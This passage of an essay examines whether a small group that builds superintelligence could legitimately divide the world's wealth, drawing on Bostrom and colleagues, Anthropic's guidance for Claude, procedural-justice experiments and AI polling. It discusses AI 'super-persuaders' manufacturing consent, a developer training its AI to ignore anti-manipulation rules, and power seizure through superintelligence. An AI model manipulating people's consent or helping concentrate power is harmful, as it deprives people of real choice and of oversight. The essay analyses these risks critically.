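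Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might learn people's preferences from their behaviour, without holding a vote, and even anticipate how those preferences will change. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that political legitimacy comes from informed consent, and people can't commit themselves to the result of a process they don't understand. It accepts that good outcomes also matter.

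*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a related objection that would apply even if the predictions were perfect. A legal order depends on general rules and open, neutral procedures, which an AI bypasses when it imposes whatever it calculates is best. Every goal written into an AI also favours some values over others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

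Imperfect predictions would be worse. An AI that was right about 95% of the world's people would be wrong about 415 million. Those people would have no way to correct the mistake, whereas someone who dislikes the options on a ballot can at least write a letter or start a party. Predictions also miss what people would decide after arguing with one another. Officials could use an AI's estimates to choose which questions to put to people, as long as people still answer for themselves.

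### Consent that an AI produced

Asking for people's consent isn't enough if an AI can talk them into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could get almost any person or group to accept almost any deal unless they had a comparable AI to help them. They conclude that consent could no longer be the main thing that makes a transaction acceptable. People would need protections like those the law gives children.

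Such a system would also make votes uninformative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would support a plan after careful thought, and that in an ordinary campaign, plans they would support win 80% of the time and plans they would reject win 20% of the time. A win then raises the chance that they would support the plan after careful thought from 50% to 80%. If a super-persuader can make either kind of plan win 99% of the time, a win leaves the chance at 50%, however large the majority.

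Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal on their behalf. But nobody outside the project has such an AI, and a guardian supplied by the ten would give Cara little protection, because they are the other party to the deal.

Anthropic tells its AI model Claude to suspect that it is manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing them, or if they would be upset to find out. This rule is useful for an honest AI, but voters can't rely on it unless they can inspect what the AI told them. A dishonest developer could also train its AI to ignore the rule.

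The ten could avoid the problem by asking people before building anything that persuasive. People would then know less about what they were agreeing to, so a single early vote shouldn't settle everything. It could decide whether to allow the project and what limits to put on it. The details of the division could wait for a second vote, after independent advisers had become available and with enough time for people to change their minds.

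### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask of the process

Bostrom and colleagues, whose case for universal benefit appears throughout the debate, also set requirements for how people make decisions during the transition to superintelligence:

- Whoever governs it should combine unusual wisdom and technical understanding with the ability to rethink problems from first principles.
- They should be able to decide quickly and act worldwide, or else slow AI development down until ordinary decision-making can keep up.
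- They should be able to adapt laws, principles and norms to the new circumstances.

None of these requirements includes consent or a vote. Bostrom and colleagues say the decision-maker could be an individual, so a wise, fast and flexible dictator would satisfy all three. The ten might too, if they were wise and hadn't made their division permanent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability as widely valued, and they write that some such norms may have to go while others may need more protection than ever. Their list, which they don't claim is complete, covers only the considerations they think deserve more weight than usual when superintelligence is on the way, whatever weight people gave them before, so it doesn't imply that consent is unimportant.

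They give several reasons to value political participation: it brings in information, it makes decisions reflect more people's interests, and it may be good in itself. They add in a footnote that it may make decisions seem legitimate. A superintelligence could weaken the first two reasons by knowing more than the voters and already understanding what they want. If voting then only made things worse for the voters, wanting to take part might come to seem "quaint and perverse".

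But an AI that knows people's interests won't necessarily serve them. The ten's AI might understand Cara perfectly and still work for the ten. Votes provide information, but they also let people remove a ruler who has stopped caring about them, and better predictions don't replace that power. A drafter who borrows the universal benefit requirement from Bostrom and colleagues should therefore add a separate consent requirement.

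### When there is no time to ask

Urgent danger is probably the best excuse the ten could offer. Suppose a reckless company was six months from building a superintelligence that would have killed everyone, and the only way to stop it was for the ten to build theirs first. You may push a stranger out of the path of a car without asking, and it would be odd for the stranger to complain that you hadn't asked.

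The excuse applies only when the danger is real and there is no time for a better process. The rescuers should do no more than the rescue requires, and they shouldn't have helped to create the danger. If five companies are racing, each can claim that the other four have created an emergency, but all five are helping to cause it.

Delay could also lead to deaths, because a safe superintelligence might save many of the roughly 62 million people who die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. But if a year of consultation and safety work lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would on average save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death that year. So the case for skipping the consultation depends on the year making very little difference to safety.

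States might also be able to make time by postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. According to the paper, this would give up some benefits and could open paths to authoritarian rule, though the risk of authoritarian rule would be smaller than on the present course. If states could enforce such an agreement, a developer could no longer say there was no time to consult people.

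An emergency that justified taking power doesn't justify keeping it. Arneson tries to show otherwise by imagining a mountain so tall that the climbers never get off it, where he thinks the guides should still rule. But after ten years on the mountain, the novices would be experienced climbers themselves. The Roman Republic normally limited its emergency dictators to six months, until Sulla and then Caesar held the office without that limit. Before a developer uses special powers in an emergency, it should name the date on which they end.

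### Whether today's developers have legitimacy

No current developer is as secretive as the imaginary ten, and none has promised equal shares, but recent work on AI developers raises many of the same objections.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares three kinds of project for building advanced AI. It argues that beyond a certain stage, a company would be making decisions for humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits broadly. A single country running its own project would also be deciding for humanity. A project that the United States ran with its allies would raise fewer concerns if several democratically accountable governments took part. But even if those allies included the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, about seven-eighths of the world's people would live outside the participating countries.

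Publishing the rules that an AI follows doesn't give people a say in choosing them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that people in dozens of countries use Claude, while a team in San Francisco chose its values. It praises Anthropic for thinking carefully but argues that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy", because no democratic body has the authority to set the principles. It adds that Anthropic has shown the public can help write such principles, which makes it harder to argue that asking people is impractical.

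Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes a test for illegitimate power. Claude should ask whether someone is gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether the power is subject to courts, elections or other checks, and whether they are acting openly. It should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether most of the people affected would endorse the action. Anthropic applies the test to itself and lists a takeover by its staff among the worst possible outcomes. It also says it would rather start from a balance of power like today's than from a more centralised world built on appealing values, partly because it cares about a fair and inclusive process.

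The ten would fail this test, since they worked in secret and nobody could check them. A company that built superintelligence openly might do better on it than it should, because the guidance gives "building better products" as an example of a fair way to gain power. That is reasonable for a phone company, whose customers can buy another brand, but people who never buy anything from an AI company may still die if its product escapes control.

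Other work is about how developers could choose an AI's principles when people disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes standards that developers could justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. It adds that when people use AI to exercise power over others, the standards should be legitimate as well as fair. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) similarly argues that developers should align AI with principles that result from fair processes.

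Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three current methods of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgments from many people, training AI on human ratings of its answers, and giving it a written constitution. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three gives an AI's controversial answers enough political legitimacy, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary of their paper by the philosophy research group MINT. A developer that used one of these methods to decide how to divide the world's wealth would have the same problem with far more at stake.

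*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy differently, as people's recognition that someone is exercising power rightfully. It argues that consultation and oversight help earn that recognition only if the representatives are credible, ordinary people can understand the reasons, and reviewers have real power. These are good standards for a drafter to adopt. But once AI is very persuasive, legitimacy must require more than recognition, because a developer could use AI to win recognition it doesn't deserve.

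### What a developer would have to show

A developer that wants to defend both its process and its outcome should be able to produce the evidence in the middle column. The right-hand column lists what the developer is likely to offer instead.

| Claim | What would support it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was acceptable | Independent experts published their estimates before the project went ahead | The project turned out well |
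| People agreed to the project | They, or representatives they could remove, voted on whether to build it | They like the way the developer shares the proceeds |
| People abroad had a say | Bodies that represent them could change or block the plan | The developer's home government approved |
| Nobody manipulated the decision | People voted before highly persuasive AI existed, or had capable advisers that the developer didn't choose | A very large majority said yes |
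| The division is fair | The developer published its reasons, compared other formulas and had to answer objections | Everyone receives the same number of something |
| The developer can't take the shares back | Someone the recipients can remove controls the payments and the AI | The developer has always been generous |
| People can correct mistakes | The rules set dates for review and say who may change what | The developer promises to listen |
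| Any emergency was genuine | The danger came from somebody else, there was no time to ask, and the special powers had an end date | A rival was also racing |

A developer can repair some failures later, for instance by handing over control of the payments or letting people vote on a new formula. But it can't ask people whether to take a risk they have already survived, so the evidence for the first two claims has to exist before the superintelligence is built.

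## What experiments and surveys show about fair procedures

Even if everyone in the world accepted the ten engineers' equal shares without complaint, that would not give the ten the legitimacy they lacked, because people also accept things out of fear or habit, or because they see no alternative. Still, a settlement that people accept is more likely to last, and what they accept or resent shows what they value. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both, usually by varying the decision procedure and what the people affected get from it.

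### Judging a share by how it came about

People usually judge what they get by comparing it with what others get. In two experiments reported in *How do I judge my outcome*, Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) found that participants who didn't know what another person had received judged their own outcome largely by the procedure, such as whether they had been able to give an opinion. Participants who knew the other person's outcome relied on the procedure less.

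If a developer negotiated a secret deal with each country, people would therefore have to judge the deals mostly by the negotiations. People can easily compare a published equal payment with what others get, so the amount would probably matter more to them. But nobody could compare it with what a different formula would have paid, and suspicion about how the ten chose their formula might still make people think less of the payment.

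The procedure also matters more when the outcome is bad. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that people reacted worst when an unfavourable outcome followed an unfair procedure. If either the outcome or the procedure was good, the other made less difference. In one experiment, people did clerical work and then had a chance to take money that wasn't theirs. Those who had received unfair pay through an unfair procedure stole the most. A survey of 1,100 bank employees found a similar pattern in their commitment to the bank.

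Most of the samples were American, but the pattern also appeared in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't calculate an average effect, because the studies measured things as different as theft and trust in management. Their table includes only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so it can't show how often researchers looked for the pattern and didn't find it.

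*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity* (1994) covers three studies of layoffs, one of people who had lost their jobs, one of colleagues who had kept theirs, and one of employees who knew they would soon have to leave. People who thought the procedure unfair reacted worse the worse the outcome seemed, but among those who thought it fair, reactions were unrelated to how bad the outcome seemed.

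Brockner and Wiesenfeld also list six things that earlier researchers thought made a procedure seem fair. The people in charge should be consistent, set aside their own interests, use accurate information, allow corrections, represent everyone affected and follow ethical standards. The ten engineers were consistent because they gave everyone the same share, but they represented nobody, and if their division is permanent, they allow no corrections. Explaining the decision properly and treating people with respect also help, and take a developer little effort.

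### Getting the outcome you wanted

Procedure mattered much less in experiments on public policy. Political scientists in Sweden ran 27 of them, plus one more to check the results. In 18, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received an average of $290 and had to choose between keeping it for a party and giving it to Doctors Without Borders. The researchers asked people which outcome they wanted, varied how the decision was made, and then asked how willing people were to accept it.

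The table converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. An effect of 0.40 means that getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 40% of the whole scale.

| Decision | Difference in procedure | Participants | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban religious symbols in schools | Referendum instead of officials | 312 adults | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ban begging locally | Referendum instead of elected council | 1,001 adults | 0.02 | 0.42 |
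| Keep or donate the class's money | One fair vote instead of a forced second vote | 210 pupils | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Simple average of the 27 main experiments | | | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The preferred outcome had a statistically significant effect in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. The 0.02 in the begging experiment could easily be due to chance. People's preferences weren't necessarily selfish, since someone might oppose a ban on begging out of concern for the poor.

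People also rated the procedure as fairer when they got the outcome they wanted, in 25 of the 27 experiments. In the begging experiment, this raised fairness ratings by 0.26, about twice as much as holding a referendum did. If a developer paid everyone generously and then asked whether the process had been fair, many people would say yes partly because they liked the money, so their answers wouldn't be independent evidence about the process.

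### What this predicts for an imposed settlement

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the earlier research measured how fair people thought a procedure was. That perception is closely linked to acceptance, but it depends partly on whether people won. The Swedish researchers changed the procedure itself, which had a smaller effect. They also averaged the results for winners and losers together. If a better procedure raised acceptance by 0.2 among losers and not at all among winners, the average in an evenly divided group would be 0.1.

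The type of decision may matter too. Much of the earlier work concerned decisions about individuals, such as who loses a job or gets a raise. A worldwide dividend is closer to a public policy, so the Swedish results are probably the better guide. But nearly all the Swedish experiments compared procedures that a democracy might reasonably use. None tested a vote against ten strangers deciding everything in secret. The nearest case is the forced second vote, in which the organisers interfered on behalf of the side that had lost. It produced one of the largest effects of procedure.

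The results suggest that most people would accept a generous imposed settlement at first. Cara's income would rise from $2,000 to $40,000 a year under the floor discussed earlier, and she would probably be pleased, whoever had decided it. The strongest resentment would come from people who thought they had lost, such as Ana if her income fell, or anyone who had opposed building superintelligence at all. A fair process might not satisfy all of them. Some psychologists have found that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little about how it was reached.

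Trouble is more likely when payments fall. If the layoff studies are a good guide, people who thought the original process was fair would tolerate a cut much better than people who thought it was unfair. A fair process therefore helps a settlement most when payments are falling. Developers may be tempted to skip it because it adds little to their popularity while payments are high.

People can also like a payment but distrust whoever makes it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome is fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on whether the procedure is fair. People might welcome their shares but oppose letting the ten decide anything else.

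Consulting people afterwards would probably not repair this. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007) found in two experiments, reported in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, that being allowed to speak improved people's view of a procedure less when they depended heavily on the authority. They propose that dependent people suspect the authority may ignore them. Cara would depend on the owners of a superintelligence more than most people have ever depended on anyone.

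Work by the political scientist Esaiasson is a little more encouraging. In a survey experiment and a real case, politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, but the people who lost found that hard to believe. A developer could make its attention easier to believe by publishing what each group asked for and what changed as a result.

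### Choosing rules without knowing your own position

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested Rawls's veil of ignorance with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four players who gathered wood from separate fields, some with many more trees than others. The participant decided whether an AI assistant should help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

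*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) includes a chart showing that almost three-quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, a much larger share than among people who knew their field. In the first study, the odds of making that choice were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, for example, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

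The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". People still saw charts of who would get what, but the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The wording evidently matters. A developer who ran such an exercise to choose a formula could influence the answer by how it described the options, so someone independent should write the descriptions.

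After the game, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked them to choose again for a hypothetical further round. Some participants had gained from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it. The table shows how many of them repeated it in the second study.

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
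| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

People who chose to help the worst-off were more likely to keep to that choice if they had made it behind the veil, but the veil had no such effect for the other rule. This may partly be because some people who knew they had a poor field chose to help poor fields out of self-interest, and so switched when they got a good one. The further round also involved no money. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no statistically significant difference to whether people kept to their choice.

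The studies also offer evidence on whether people share to protect themselves, as the insurance argument assumes. In the first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in their choices, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5% and their political views even less. People gave their reasons after choosing, however, so some may have been justifying choices they had made on other grounds. In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off even though researchers had told them the other players were computer bots, which is hard to explain as pure concern for others.

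This is moderate evidence that people who don't know their own position would reject a rule that maximises the total. It doesn't show that they would choose equal shares, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules. The researchers mention earlier laboratory work that found support for combining a guaranteed floor with a larger total, a combination closer to what most windfall proposals would do.

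Dworkin's objection to the veil still applies, since one participant chose for the whole group, in secret, and the other players had no say.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would end only once there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would keep superintelligence safe and under control. By the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in a newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right.

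The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, how large a majority would count as strong, or whether the public means one country or the whole world. The signatures can't settle those questions, because the 50,000 signatories are self-selected and make up about 0.0006% of humanity.

The accompanying poll is better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It also cites polls from earlier that year by YouGov, Pew Research and Quinnipiac University.

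| View | Share of US adults | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| It should be developed only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 34% | Same |
| It should be developed "as quickly as possible" | 5% | Same |
| AI development should be "slow, heavily regulated" | 73% | Same |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | Quinnipiac, April 2025 |
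| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | Pew, April 2025 |
| Concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies | 74% | YouGov, March 2025 |

News reports often add the first two rows together. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two figures separately, which matters to anyone seeking consent because proof of safety might win over the 34%, but the 30% would still object. Nobody has set a threshold for strong buy-in, so it is unclear whether support from the rest of the country would be enough.

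The institute campaigns for the ban that its poll found support for, so its summaries need careful reading. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. Roughly 31% of adults fall between that group and the 64%, and they may be undecided or content with a middle course. In the institute's press release, Hardin (2026) concludes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. The figures support that conclusion for the United States, especially as polls by other organisations also found widespread distrust, but an American poll doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the world.

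The institute also asked who should determine the trajectory of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. About half of adults favoured scientific organisations of some kind, while far fewer favoured AI companies or their leaders. These answers show little support for letting a company decide alone, but they don't show that people want a worldwide vote. Many people seem willing to let experts decide if the experts don't work for the companies.

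These results are much weaker evidence of who people think should get the gains. Creating abundance was among the top reasons people gave for developing advanced AI, and concentration of power was among the top reasons against, which suggests some support for sharing. But a person who fears concentrated power might want a dividend, a break-up of the companies or no superintelligence at all. Pollsters would learn more if they included foreigners, offered people specific amounts, said who would pay, and asked separately whether the payment changes their view of building the technology. Alaska's 1999 vote involved real money, but the voters were defending a dividend they already received and didn't have to share with anyone outside the state.

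### From a £1.50 bonus to a permanent decision

Participants in the tree-harvesting game could earn at most £1.50 from their harvest, and most sessions took 11 to 12 minutes. The Swedish classes' decisions involved roughly $14 per pupil. These findings may not apply to an irreversible decision about survival and most of the world's wealth.

Fair procedures could matter more or less to people when the stakes are higher. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, the procedure made no difference to how people reacted to the outcome when the issue was important to them. In a German survey experiment before a 2011 state election, people wanted more direct control over decisions that affected their core interests. Both findings could hold, because people may insist on a say before a vital decision and then judge it by the result.

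The layoff studies are the best reason to think that procedure still matters when much is at stake, since losing a job is far more serious than losing a share of some trees. But the researchers measured how fair people thought their layoff was and did not control how employers carried it out, so employees who were coping badly for other reasons may have judged the procedure more harshly.

People's reactions to permanent decisions are harder to study. Someone who loses a referendum can campaign for another, and a laid-off worker can look for a new job. *It's Not Over When It's Over* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2022) points out that research has focused more on what happens before a decision than on what follows it. If people accept defeat partly because they expect another chance, experiments on ordinary decisions will overestimate how readily they would accept a permanent one.

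Another gap is that experimenters usually ask people whether they accept a decision minutes after it is made, while a permanent settlement has to satisfy people born long afterwards. Someone who has received $40,000 a year since birth may feel no gratitude for it and care much more about why ten families from the distant past chose the formula.

A developer could test some of this before anything becomes permanent. It could pay a dividend in 200 towns for several years, letting residents of half the towns choose the formula and imposing the same formulas on the others. It would then cut the payments everywhere by the same proportion and compare how the two groups reacted. Participants would have to agree to the possible cut beforehand. Even that experiment would differ from the real situation, because it would involve no risk of extinction and everyone in it would know that it was going to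 end.
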